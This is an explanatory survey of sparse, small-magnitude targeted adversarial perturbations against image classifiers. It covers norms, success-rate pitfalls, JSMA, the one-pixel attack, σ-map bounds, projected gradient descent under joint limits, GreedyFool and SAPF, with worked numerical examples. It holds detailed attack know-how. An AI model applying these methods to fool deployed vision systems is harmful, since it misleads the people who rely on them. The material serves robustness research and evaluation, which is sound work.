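# Sparse, small-magnitude adversarial perturbations and targeted model responses

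## What sparse, small perturbations are and what counts as a targeted response

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a neural network's input, computed to make the network answer wrongly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A picture is stored as numbers, and the perturbation is the difference between the altered numbers and the originals. It is sparse if it changes only a few of the numbers, and small if it changes each of them only slightly. A targeted attack must produce one answer chosen in advance, such as making a road-sign classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong answer.

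### From pixels to scores and back

A classifier receives a colour picture as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs often rescale to run from 0 to 1. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes of object, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. A position is one place in the input that a perturbation can change, but papers count positions differently. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once however many of its channels change, while an earlier attack they compare against counts every changed channel. Changing all three channels of one pixel therefore counts as one position under the first method and three under the second.

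The network passes the numbers through its layers and ends with one score per class, called a logit. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become about 87%, 12% and 2%. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the label stays right as long as the margin is above zero.

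The gradient of a score with respect to the input has one entry for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights while the picture stays fixed, whereas an attacker uses them to adjust the picture and leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose a classifier has a margin of 30 on an input of six numbers, and the gradient of the margin is (2, −3, 3, 2, −4, 2). Lowering the first number by one level reduces the margin by 2, and raising the second by one level reduces it by 3. An attacker who may change every number by up to 2 levels should move each one the full 2 levels against the sign of its gradient, so the perturbation is (−2, +2, −2, −2, +2, −2). The margin falls by 2 × (2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 2) = 32, to −2, and the label changes.

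This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the perturbation, ε the size of the step, θ the network's weights, and J the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label y. A targeted attack instead uses the loss for the chosen label and steps in the opposite direction. Because real networks are not linear, the gradient is reliable only close to the point where the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the perturbation back whenever it leaves the allowed set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method the standard test.

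### Three measures of size

A norm measures how large a list of numbers is. The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero entries, the ℓ1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. (The ℓ2 norm, ordinary straight-line distance, is also common.) The table applies them to three perturbations of the six-number input.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
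| (−2, +2, −2, −2, +2, −2) | 6 | 12 | 2 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, +8, 0) | 1 | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| (0, +2, 0, 0, +2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

The perturbation that changes all six numbers and the one that changes a single number are equally effective. The single change is four times as large measured by ℓ∞ but one sixth as large measured by ℓ0, so which perturbation is smaller depends on the measure. The perturbation in the bottom row stays within both a limit of two positions and a limit of 2 levels, and it fails even though no other pair of positions would have done better.

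Goodfellow and colleagues' account of why adversarial examples exist explains the difficulty. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε can shift the output by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n while the ℓ∞ norm stays at ε, so many invisible changes to a large image can add up to a large change in the output. If the attacker can change only k inputs, the sum has only k terms. An attack on 30 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, for example, leaves out 99% of the terms. The attacker will choose the positions with the largest gradient entries, but how much this helps depends on how unequal the entries are.

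### Success, access and two easily confused percentages

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists several goals an attacker may have, including lowering the classifier's confidence, causing any wrong label, and making a given input receive a given label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with the label the attacker chose. Some targets are easier to reach than others. For example, it is easier to get a cat classified as a dog than as a car. Carlini and Wagner therefore separate three cases, in which the target is a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class for that picture, or the hardest. A result for the easiest class is close to an untargeted result.

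Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack the attacker has the network and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Those outputs may be only a label, the full set of probabilities or, as *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes, even the value of the loss. An attacker without gradients can also compute a perturbation on another model and try it on the model under attack, which is known as transfer.

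The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets its stated criterion. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model gets right and still gets right under attack. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right, and an untargeted attack on those 900 succeeds on 630. The attack success rate is 630/900, or 70%. The 270 survivors make a robust accuracy of 270/1,000, or 27%. In general,

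robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

where clean accuracy is the share the model gets right with no attack, here 90%.

The formula does not hold for targeted attacks. If a targeted attack on the same 900 pictures changes 180 to the chosen label and 150 to some third label, and leaves 570 correct, its success rate is 20%. The formula would give a robust accuracy of 72%, but the true figure is 57%. From the success rate alone, a reader can conclude only that robust accuracy is at most 72%.

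Success rates also depend on which inputs are counted. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts only attacks on images that the model originally classified correctly. If an evaluation includes misclassified images, some attacks succeed without changing anything. Carlini and Wagner point out that this happens on a fifth of the inputs when the classifier has 80% accuracy and the attack may choose any wrong label. Criteria for success can also differ between papers. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) compared their untargeted attack with Papernot and colleagues' targeted one by giving the latter random targets and counting any change of label as a success. This applies the same criterion to both attacks, but the resulting rate for the older attack is no longer a targeted success rate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for evaluators,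 therefore advises stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely and reporting clean accuracy as well.

### Small changes everywhere, or large changes in a few places

The earliest adversarial examples for deep networks were targeted. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked a label and searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would produce it. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel value was under 2 levels out of 255, but the changes were spread across the picture. Many of the perturbations also transferred to networks with a different design or different training data.

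The fast gradient sign method followed, and with it a practical defence. Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let every pixel move by a quarter of the full range and counted any wrong label as a success. Adversarial training cut the network's error under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later gave the idea its general form:

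minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part finds the perturbation δ in an allowed set S that maximizes the loss L. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. Any resulting protection covers the perturbations in S. If S contains every perturbation that changes each input number by at most ε, it excludes turning a single pixel from black to white but includes changing a few numbers by at most ε each.

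Papernot and colleagues instead limited the number of pixels changed. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is white-box and targeted. It computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class's score with respect to every pixel. For each pair of pixels, it then computes two sums. The first, α, is how fast the target's score rises as the two pixels brighten, and the second, β, is how fast all the other scores together rise. Among the pairs with α above zero and β below zero, the attack picks the one with the largest −α·β, sets both pixels to full brightness, and repeats the process on the altered picture. It works in pairs because single pixels rarely meet both conditions, while one pixel of a pair can make up for a small flaw in the other. The search ends when the network gives the target label or when the attack has used 14.5% of the pixels.

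On MNIST, the attack reached the chosen digit in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, which targeted every wrong digit for every picture. Successful attempts changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The team made each change as large as the format allows because smaller steps required changing more pixels, the same trade-off as in the six-number example. In a test with human participants, people still named about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had altered less than 14.29% of the pixels, compared with 95.3% for clean images. The digits stayed legible, though people may still have noticed the changes. The method also scales badly. Carlini and Wagner estimated that searching over pairs of pixels takes 2³⁶ operations per step for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and recorded JSMA as failing there.

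*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) takes sparsity to its limit by changing a single pixel. The attack is black-box and needs only the class probabilities. It uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions by recombining them. Each candidate is five numbers: the coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. In the main experiments, the search starts with 400 candidates and creates 400 more in each round, for at most 100 rounds. A new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher probability. The table gives Su and colleagues' success rates with one whole pixel changed and no limit on the size of the change.

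| Test pictures | Criterion | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | targeted | 19.8% | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | untargeted | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, original | targeted | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | untargeted | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The attack became famous for its high untargeted success rates. For the Kaggle pictures, Su and colleagues counted an untargeted success whenever at least one of nine targeted attempts worked, so the gap between those two rows is the difference between reaching any of the nine target labels and reaching a specific one. The Kaggle version also contains blurred, rotated and noisy pictures, and the team attacked some that the networks already misclassified. On the original set, they used only correctly classified pictures, and the targeted rate fell to 6% or less.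 Part of that fall may come from the search, which they cut to 300 candidates and 50 rounds to save time. Changing three pixels instead of one raised targeted success on the AllConv network and the Kaggle pictures from 19.8% to 40.6%.

In the Kaggle experiments, the chosen pixel changed by an average of 123 to 145 levels per channel, about half the available range. A follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), made the search favour smaller changes and reduced the average to 19.39 levels per channel, but it changed five pixels instead of one. That average does not limit how much any one position can change.

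By 2018, attackers could limit either the number of pixels they changed or the size of each change. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) note that sparse attacks leave pixels that stand out from their surroundings, while ℓ∞ attacks have to alter every pixel. They combine both limits in their attacks, but count any change of label as a success.

Fixing the label in advance could make it much harder to keep a perturbation both sparse and small, and Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results give reason to expect this. They ran separate attacks for separate norms on Inception v3, which takes 89,401-pixel images, and every attack succeeded. When the attack could change any pixel, the largest change at any position averaged about 1 level for an untargeted attack, 1.5 for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely class. When they minimised the number of pixels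 changed and left the size of each change free, the averages were 48, 410 and 5,200 pixels. A random target thus required about 1.5 times the magnitude but more than eight times as many pixels. More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that targeted attacks need only modestly more distortion than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrows as images get larger. However, they measured distortion by ℓ2 and let the attack change every position, the setting in which a target adds little difficulty. It remains to be seen whether a perturbation can change only a few positions, each only slightly, and still produce the response the attacker chose beforehand.

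## Setting the limits on positions and magnitude

Before running an attack under joint limits, a tester has to choose what counts as a position, how many positions may change (k), and how far each may move (ε). Published tests differ on all three, and these differences can reverse a comparison between two attacks.

### The targeted problem

Let x be the original image, with its input numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1, δ the perturbation, f the network's scores and t the label chosen in advance. The attacker's problem is

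minimise over δ: L(f(x + δ), t)

subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write targeted attacks in this form but leave the set of allowed perturbations unspecified. The joint limits are one choice of that set. L is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to t. It only guides the search, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. For example, a perturbation that raises the target's probability from 1% to 30% cuts the loss from 4.6 to 1.2, but the attack still fails if another label has 40%.

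The last condition keeps the altered image valid. Together with the magnitude limit, it restricts each value to the range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). With ε at 10/255, a value of 250 can fall by 10 levels but rise by only 5, and a value of 0 can only rise.

An attack has to respect these limits while it searches. Modas and colleagues tested an attack that minimised the ℓ1 norm but ignored the valid pixel range. It changed the label of almost every ImageNet picture by altering 0.037% of the pixels on average, but its success rate fell to 13% once they clipped the results to the range 0 to 255. When so few pixels change, each one contributes much of the effect, and clipping removes it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found the same with a magnitude limit in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. Attacks that stayed within the limit throughout the search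 kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success than attacks trimmed only at the end. A low success rate from a trimmed perturbation is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust.

The position limit is harder to handle mathematically than the magnitude limit because the set of perturbations it allows is not convex. The average of two perturbations that each change k positions may change 2k. Many attacks therefore replace the limit with something easier to work with. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, add a penalty of λ for each changed position, so the attack determines how many positions change, with no limit set beforehand. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, multiply the perturbation by a mask whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most k. A mask with 2k entries of one half meets that requirement,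 so a tester still has to count the changed positions in the result. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses penalties for both sparsity and magnitude.

| Source | Limit on positions | Limit on magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | at most k pixels | the same at every pixel, or set by the surrounding pixels |
| Zhu and colleagues | penalty per changed channel value | at most ε |
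| Imtiaz and colleagues | mask over channel values, summing to at most k | at most ε |
| Shirian and colleagues | none, but an ℓ1 budget | at most a chosen cap |
| *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* | penalty | penalty |
| Croce and colleagues | at most k pixels or k channel values | none beyond the valid range |

An ℓ1 budget cannot replace a position limit because it does not restrict how many values an attack changes. A perturbation that changes at most k positions by at most ε each has an ℓ1 norm of at most kε, but a perturbation within that norm can still break either limit. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues allow a total change of 4 on the 0-to-1 scale. If no value may move by more than 16/255, an attack must change at least 64 of the 3,072 values to spend that budget, and it may change all of them. Lowering the cap makes the changes smaller but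 increases the minimum number of positions needed to spend the budget.

### Pixels or channel values

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Imtiaz and colleagues use, has 89,401 pixels and 268,203 channel values. A limit of 2,000 channel values allows changes to 0.75% of the input, spread over anywhere from 667 to 2,000 pixels. A limit of 2,000 pixels allows up to 6,000 channel values to change, or 2.2% of the input.

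Croce and Hein count whole pixels. Cinà, Villani and colleagues count channel values in *$\sigma$-zero* (2024), as do Imtiaz and colleagues. Imtiaz and colleagues point out that SparseFool and *GreedyFool* (2020), another sparse attack, average each pixel's change over its three channels and count the nonzero averages. Taken literally, that rule would miss a pixel whose only changes are a 5-level rise in red and a 5-level fall in green.

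The word "pixel" is also ambiguous. Imtiaz and colleagues describe k = 400 as 0.15% of pixels, which is correct only if each channel value counts as a pixel. 400 is 0.45% of the 89,401 actual pixels.

Croce and colleagues call the two kinds of limit "not directly comparable", and their results show how much the choice matters. They ran the same black-box attack under each kind of limit with the same k, counted any wrong label as a success, and allowed changes of any magnitude within the valid range. The table gives the error rates (100% minus robust accuracy).

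| Model | k | Error, counting pixels | Error, counting channel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit | 24 | 85.7% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with an ℓ1 limit | 24 | 81.0% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG | 50 | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 95.8% | 88.8% |

The gap ranges from about 5 to 43 percentage points, so no fixed correction converts one kind of result into the other. But changing k channel values affects at most k pixels, and changing k pixels affects at most 3k channel values. The best possible success rate for k pixels therefore lies between the best rates for k and for 3k channel values, if the magnitude limit and the success criterion are the same.

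Gradient-based searches often leave many perturbation entries very close to zero but not exactly zero. Cinà and colleagues note that these inflate the count of changed positions, so they set entries below a threshold to zero during the search. A tester should count changed positions in the image as the model will receive it. If that image is stored in whole intensity levels, rounding removes any change smaller than half a level and may make the attack fail.

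### What the limits permit in a linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument extends to both limits at once. Let wᵢ be the rate at which the target's score gains on the original label's score as input number i increases. An attacker does best by moving the k positions with the largest |wᵢ| by ε each, so

largest possible shift = ε × (sum of the k largest |wᵢ|).

The valid-image condition can only reduce this. A targeted attack must also rank the chosen label above every other label, so overtaking the original label may not be enough.

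Suppose every |wᵢ| is 0.01 and ε is 10/255. Changing all 268,203 channel values shifts the scores by about 105, while changing 2,000 shifts them by about 0.78. If the target starts 10 points behind, the dense attack produces about ten times the shift required, but the sparse attack produces less than a tenth of it.

With these equal weights, closing a gap of 10 takes 25,500 channel values, or 9.5% of the input. Closing it with 2,000 values would require an average weight of about 0.13 at those positions, roughly thirteen times the original. If the total weight across the image stayed the same, 0.75% of the positions would then account for 9.5% of the sensitivity. The joint limits on positions and magnitude therefore prevent the perturbation from closing the gap unless sensitivity is concentrated in a few positions.

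Concentration also affects how the two limits trade off. In a linear model, doubling ε doubles the largest shift, as long as the pixels stay within their valid range. Doubling k does so only if the additional positions are as sensitive as those already chosen, and they cannot be more sensitive, because the attacker chose the most sensitive ones first. Doubling ε within the valid range therefore helps the attacker at least as much as doubling k. Real networks are nonlinear, so the trade-off has to be measured.

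There is some evidence that sensitivity is uneven. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes an experiment with the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attack used the correct direction for the 30% of positions with the largest gradient entries and random directions for the rest. The networks misclassified about 70% of the images. This attack was far from sparse, since 30% of a 299-by-299 image is about 80,000 channel values, forty times the 2,000 in the example, and the other positions also changed by the full ε. A more relevant result is that Imtiaz and colleagues reached randomly chosen targets on some images with 2,000 channel values and ε at 10/255. Sensitivity in those networks is probably far from uniform, or else it grows as the attack changes the image.

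A tester can measure how concentrated a particular model's gradient is. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, sort the gradient entries by size and take the fewest that add up to at least half of the total. They use these entries to protect parts of an image during training, but their number also measures concentration. For a targeted attack, the tester should use the gradient of the target's score minus the leading score. With a limit of 2,000 channel values, an attacker can use much of the gradient if half of the total sits in 3,000 values, but very little if it takes 80,000. The gradient describes the network only near the original image, so this count can guide the choice of k but cannot rule out an attack.

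### A magnitude limit that follows the picture

A single ε sets the same limit for every part of an image. Croce and Hein argue that a change of a given size may be invisible in foliage but noticeable in a clear sky, so a global limit must be very small to keep changes hidden everywhere. They instead compute a separate limit for each position and call these limits the σ-map.

For each channel of each pixel, they take the pixel and its left and right neighbours and compute the standard deviation of the three values. They do the same with the neighbours above and below. The local bound uses the smaller of the two:

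σ = √(min(σ horizontal, σ vertical)).

In a colour image, a channel with value x may become (1 + λσ)x. The tester chooses κ, and λ lies between −κ and κ. All three channels of a pixel share one λ, so they brighten or darken together and the colour stays roughly the same. In a grey image, x may become x + λσ.

In a flat region, both standard deviations are zero, so σ is zero and the pixel cannot change. Along a vertical edge, the values differ from left to right but stay constant from top to bottom. Because σ is computed from the smaller deviation, which is zero here, the pixel again cannot change. The same holds for horizontal edges. Croce and Hein exclude these edges because a break in a straight line is easy to see even when the new colour resembles a neighbour's. On a diagonal edge or in a rough texture, the values vary in both directions, so the pixel may change.

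The square root loosens the bound where variation is low but not zero. If the smaller deviation is 0.04, or about 10 levels, σ is 0.2. With κ at 0.4, their setting for attacking CIFAR-10 models, a channel value of 120 may move by 9.6 levels. With the same surroundings, a value of 20 may move by only 1.6 levels, and a value of 0 may not move at all. An isolated white pixel on black could move by about 70 levels. Results under the σ-map have no single ε, so they do not belong in the same column as results under a global limit.

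Croce and Hein compare images altered under global limits of about 26 levels for CIFAR-10 and 13 for ImageNet with versions limited by σ-maps. Some changes are plainly visible under the global limits, while those in the σ-map versions are very hard to find. They rely on these examples rather than a test with viewers. The bound alone does not determine how visible the changes are, since their gradient-based attack left more visible traces than their black-box attack with the same κ. The gradient-based attack always changed as many pixels as it was allowed, and they suspect that it sometimes pushed neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. Lowering κ made the traces fainter and the attack less successful.

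*GreedyFool* addresses the same problem by training a generative network to estimate where distortion will be visible. The attack uses the resulting map when selecting positions. The map can account for more of the image than a pixel and its four neighbours, but it is harder for another tester to reproduce than a formula.

### What "imperceptible" means

Researchers use the word for at least three things: a perturbation within a numerical limit, a small distance as measured by a trained network, and a change people don't notice.

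Numerical limits are the most common. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that sparsity and smoothness are often considered desirable for imperceptible perturbations. Anyone can check numerical limits exactly, but they only loosely match what people see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) says that closeness in a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation produces a large distance even though people barely notice it, while deleting a few important edges can change what people see at a small distance. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues rejected the norms as measures of visual similarity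 and collected human ratings of adversarial images to test fifteen possible replacements.

Learned distances are meant to close this gap. The best known, LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network and compares the internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it in place of a norm to bound an attack. But LPIPS is itself a neural network and has its own adversarial examples. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes image pairs that look different to people although LPIPS rates them as close, and small visual changes that produce large LPIPS distances. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images a metric rates as closer to a third. An attack that optimises against a learned distance may therefore find changes that people can easily see but the distance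 rates as small.

The remaining option is to ask people, whose answers depend on what they are asked. Papernot and colleagues asked people to name digits, which tested only whether the meaning survived. Croce and colleagues apply the same standard to sparse attacks without a magnitude limit, describing the changes as visible but harmless to the content.

Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. The perturbations could change every pixel by up to ε. Participants mostly missed them at ε = 1/255, a majority noticed them from 4/255, and over 80% noticed them at 8/255, a limit that many robustness tests use. The set-up may have helped participants, since the instructions included examples of perturbed images and each person saw one clean and four altered versions of every bird.

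Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set a stricter standard by using an equivalence test. Their 346 participants rated real and altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of the two groups differ by less than a margin fixed beforehand, here 0.2 points. Merely failing to find a difference would not show that the images look alike, because the study might be too small to detect one. They tested six attacks that recolour images or rebuild them with generative models, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, and all six failed. Images from the best attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real images. Automatic measures matched people's judgements poorly. Of fifteen that compare an altered image with its original, the most consistent rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with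 the ratings.

These thresholds do not carry over to sparse, small perturbations. A change of 8 levels everywhere adds grain to the whole picture, while the same change at 2,000 channel values leaves scattered specks. The specks may be harder to see than the grain, or easier if the background is plain. A tester can state k and ε as facts, but needs a study with viewers to call the result imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of such a study at about £215 per attack.

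## Finding positions and values with the model's gradients

An attacker working under joint limits must choose which positions to change (the support) and how far to move each one. Once the support is fixed, choosing how far to move each position is fairly easy, because each has a range of allowed values that gradient descent with clipping can search as it would in a dense attack. Choosing the support is harder because a position is either in it or not, and there are about 10⁷² ways to choose 30 of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

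In a linear model, the attacker could skip this search and take the most sensitive positions. In a real network, changing one position alters how much the others matter, so the 30 best single positions may not make the best set of 30. *GreedyFool* describes the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The attacks in this section all use heuristics, so an attack can fail even when a different set of positions would have worked.

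These attacks all need the model's gradients, and all can target a chosen label if the attacker uses a loss that falls as the model's score for that label rises. SparseFool is the main sparse white-box attack that can't target a label, because it was designed only for untargeted attacks.

### Projected gradient descent under both limits

Croce and Hein adapted projected gradient descent to joint limits. Each iteration takes a gradient step that ignores the limits, then replaces the result with the nearest image that satisfies them. For a targeted attack the step is

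y = x′ − η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

where x′ is the current image and L the loss for the target label. (Croce and Hein's own attack is untargeted, so it steps up the loss of the correct label.) Dividing by the ℓ1 norm makes η the total movement over all positions, shared out in proportion to the gradient.

The projection has three parts. Let x be the original image, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lowest and highest values that the magnitude limit and the valid pixel range allow at position i.

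1. Clip each position to its allowed range: zᵢ = max(lᵢ, min(yᵢ, uᵢ)).
2. Compute the gain from keeping the clipped value: φᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢ)² − (yᵢ − zᵢ)².
3. Keep the clipped values at the k positions with the largest gains and reset all the others to their original values.

The first term of the gain is a position's squared distance from the proposal if it goes back to its original value, and the second is that distance if it keeps the clipped value. The total squared distance is the sum over positions, so keeping the clipped values at the k positions with the largest gains and resetting the rest gives exactly the nearest allowed image. If k counts whole pixels, as it does for Croce and Hein, the attack adds the gains of a pixel's three channels before sorting.

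This example uses five positions in a grey image, with k = 2, ε = 10 levels and η = 54 levels. The gradient is the change in the target loss per level.

| Position | Original value | Gradient | Proposed change | Allowed change | Clipped change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −0.04 | +8 | −10 to +10 | +8 | 64 − 0 = 64 |
| 2 | 250 | −0.07 | +14 | −10 to +5 | +5 | 196 − 81 = 115 |
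| 3 | 60 | +0.06 | −12 | −10 to +10 | −10 | 144 − 4 = 140 |
| 4 | 180 | −0.02 | +4 | −10 to +10 | +4 | 16 − 0 = 16 |
| 5 | 3 | +0.08 | −16 | −3 to +10 | −3 | 256 − 169 = 87 |

The attack keeps positions 3 and 2, so the perturbation is (0, +5, −10, 0, 0). Sorting by the size of the proposed change would have picked position 5, which has the largest gradient entry but can fall by only 3 levels.

The nearest allowed image is not always the best one for the attacker. If the loss were linear, moving position 1 by its full 10 levels would lower it by 0.40, while moving position 2 by its full 5 levels would lower it by 0.35, so the best pair is 1 and 3. The projection selects 2 and 3 instead because the step moved position 1 by only 8 levels. More iterations do not change this. In the next one, position 2 starts from +5, so its proposed change becomes +19 and its gain rises to 165, while position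 1 starts from zero again and its gain is still 64. A step nearly four times as long would have led the projection to select the better pair.

The step size therefore affects which positions the attack changes as well as how fast it searches, so a tester should try several. Random starting points also help. In their comparison of sparse attacks, Croce and Hein ran 20 iterations from each of 10 starts. The attack needs a separate run for every value of k, and it normally uses all k positions even if fewer would be enough.

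The same method works with the σ-map, which limits each pixel's change according to local texture. For each pixel, the attack finds the multiplier, shared across channels, that brings the pixel closest to the proposal. It then clips the multiplier and uses the clipped multiplier to compute the gain.

Imtiaz and colleagues argue that projection can make perturbations less effective because it puts them at or very near the edge of the allowed set. But the best perturbation of a linear model lies on that edge, so being there is not a problem in itself. The five-position example suggests that settling on a poor support early is the greater danger.

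### Adding positions one round at a time

GreedyFool builds the support gradually and does not need k in advance. Its first stage starts from the unchanged image with an empty support. In each round it

1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current image,
2. adds the unselected pixels with the largest gradient entries, and
3. moves every selected pixel, old and new, and clips the changes to ε.

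The method stops as soon as the attack succeeds. With ε at 128 levels or more, each round adds one pixel. With a smaller ε, the first round adds one pixel, the second adds two, and so on, so 19 rounds select 190 pixels. For a targeted attack, the loss is the highest score of any other class minus the target's score, so it reaches zero when the two scores are equal.

The first stage recomputes the gradient in every round, so each addition takes account of the changes already made. But it never drops a pixel, and an early choice may become unnecessary once others are added. The second stage therefore tries to remove pixels, starting with the one changed least. It resets that pixel and rescales the remaining perturbation to each strength from 1 level up to ε. If any of these versions still succeeds, the attack keeps the weakest successful one and leaves the pixel out. Otherwise, it marks the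 pixel as necessary and goes on to the next. The network can process all the strengths in one batch, which keeps this stage fast.

In untargeted tests on ImageNet with ε at 10 levels, pruning cut the average number of changed pixels from 537 to 427. The way the attack sets the values made a larger difference. GreedyFool moves the selected positions in proportion to their gradient entries, whereas the fast gradient sign method moves them all equally. With equal moves, GreedyFool's first stage needed 1,149 pixels on average instead of 537. *GreedyFool* attributes this to the small number of positions. A dense attack adds up effects over 268,203 channel values, so it can succeed with an imprecise direction, while 537 pixels supply only about 1,600 values. In a linear model, however, equal moves would do at least as well, because every selected position should end up at its limit. The result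 therefore also suggests that the networks are noticeably nonlinear within 10 levels of the original image.

The distortion map, which estimates where a change would be visible, affects only the choice of pixels. A generator network gives each pixel a value ϱ between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adds random noise of up to 8 levels, scaled by 1 − ϱ. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell noisy images from clean ones, and the generator learns to put noise where the discriminator fails to detect it. The generator could remove all the noise by setting ϱ to 1 everywhere, so a small penalty on ϱ makes it allow some.

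When the attack ranks candidate pixels, those in the lowest quarter of ϱ keep their full gradient. The weight on the gradient then falls steadily as ϱ rises and reaches zero at the 70th percentile, so the attack cannot change the remaining 30% of the image. With both stages running, the map raised the average number of changed pixels from 427 to 552, but it lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained to detect the altered images from 75.4% to 67.9%, where guessing would give 50%. A tester who wants to know whether any perturbation within k and ε succeeds should switch the map off, because it rules out pixels that the limits allow.

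### A binary mask times a magnitude

Another approach uses separate variables for which pixels to change and how much to change them. *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2020) represents the change at each pixel as a magnitude multiplied by a selection factor of 0 or 1. A pixel changes only if its factor is 1, so limiting the sum of the factors to k ensures that at most k pixels change. The attack, known as SAPF, optimises the magnitudes and selection factors together.

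Gradient descent cannot move a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1. Fan and colleagues therefore convert the problem into an equivalent continuous one and solve it with ℓp-box ADMM. With ordinary distance, for example, the n factors can take any value from 0 to 1, but their squared distance from the point (½, …, ½) must be n/4. Each factor contributes at most ¼ to that sum, so every factor must contribute exactly ¼, which happens only when it is 0 or 1.

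The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) handles such a combination of constraints by keeping separate copies of the factors, with one held within the range from 0 to 1 and another held at the required distance. It updates the copies in turn and penalises differences between them until they nearly coincide.

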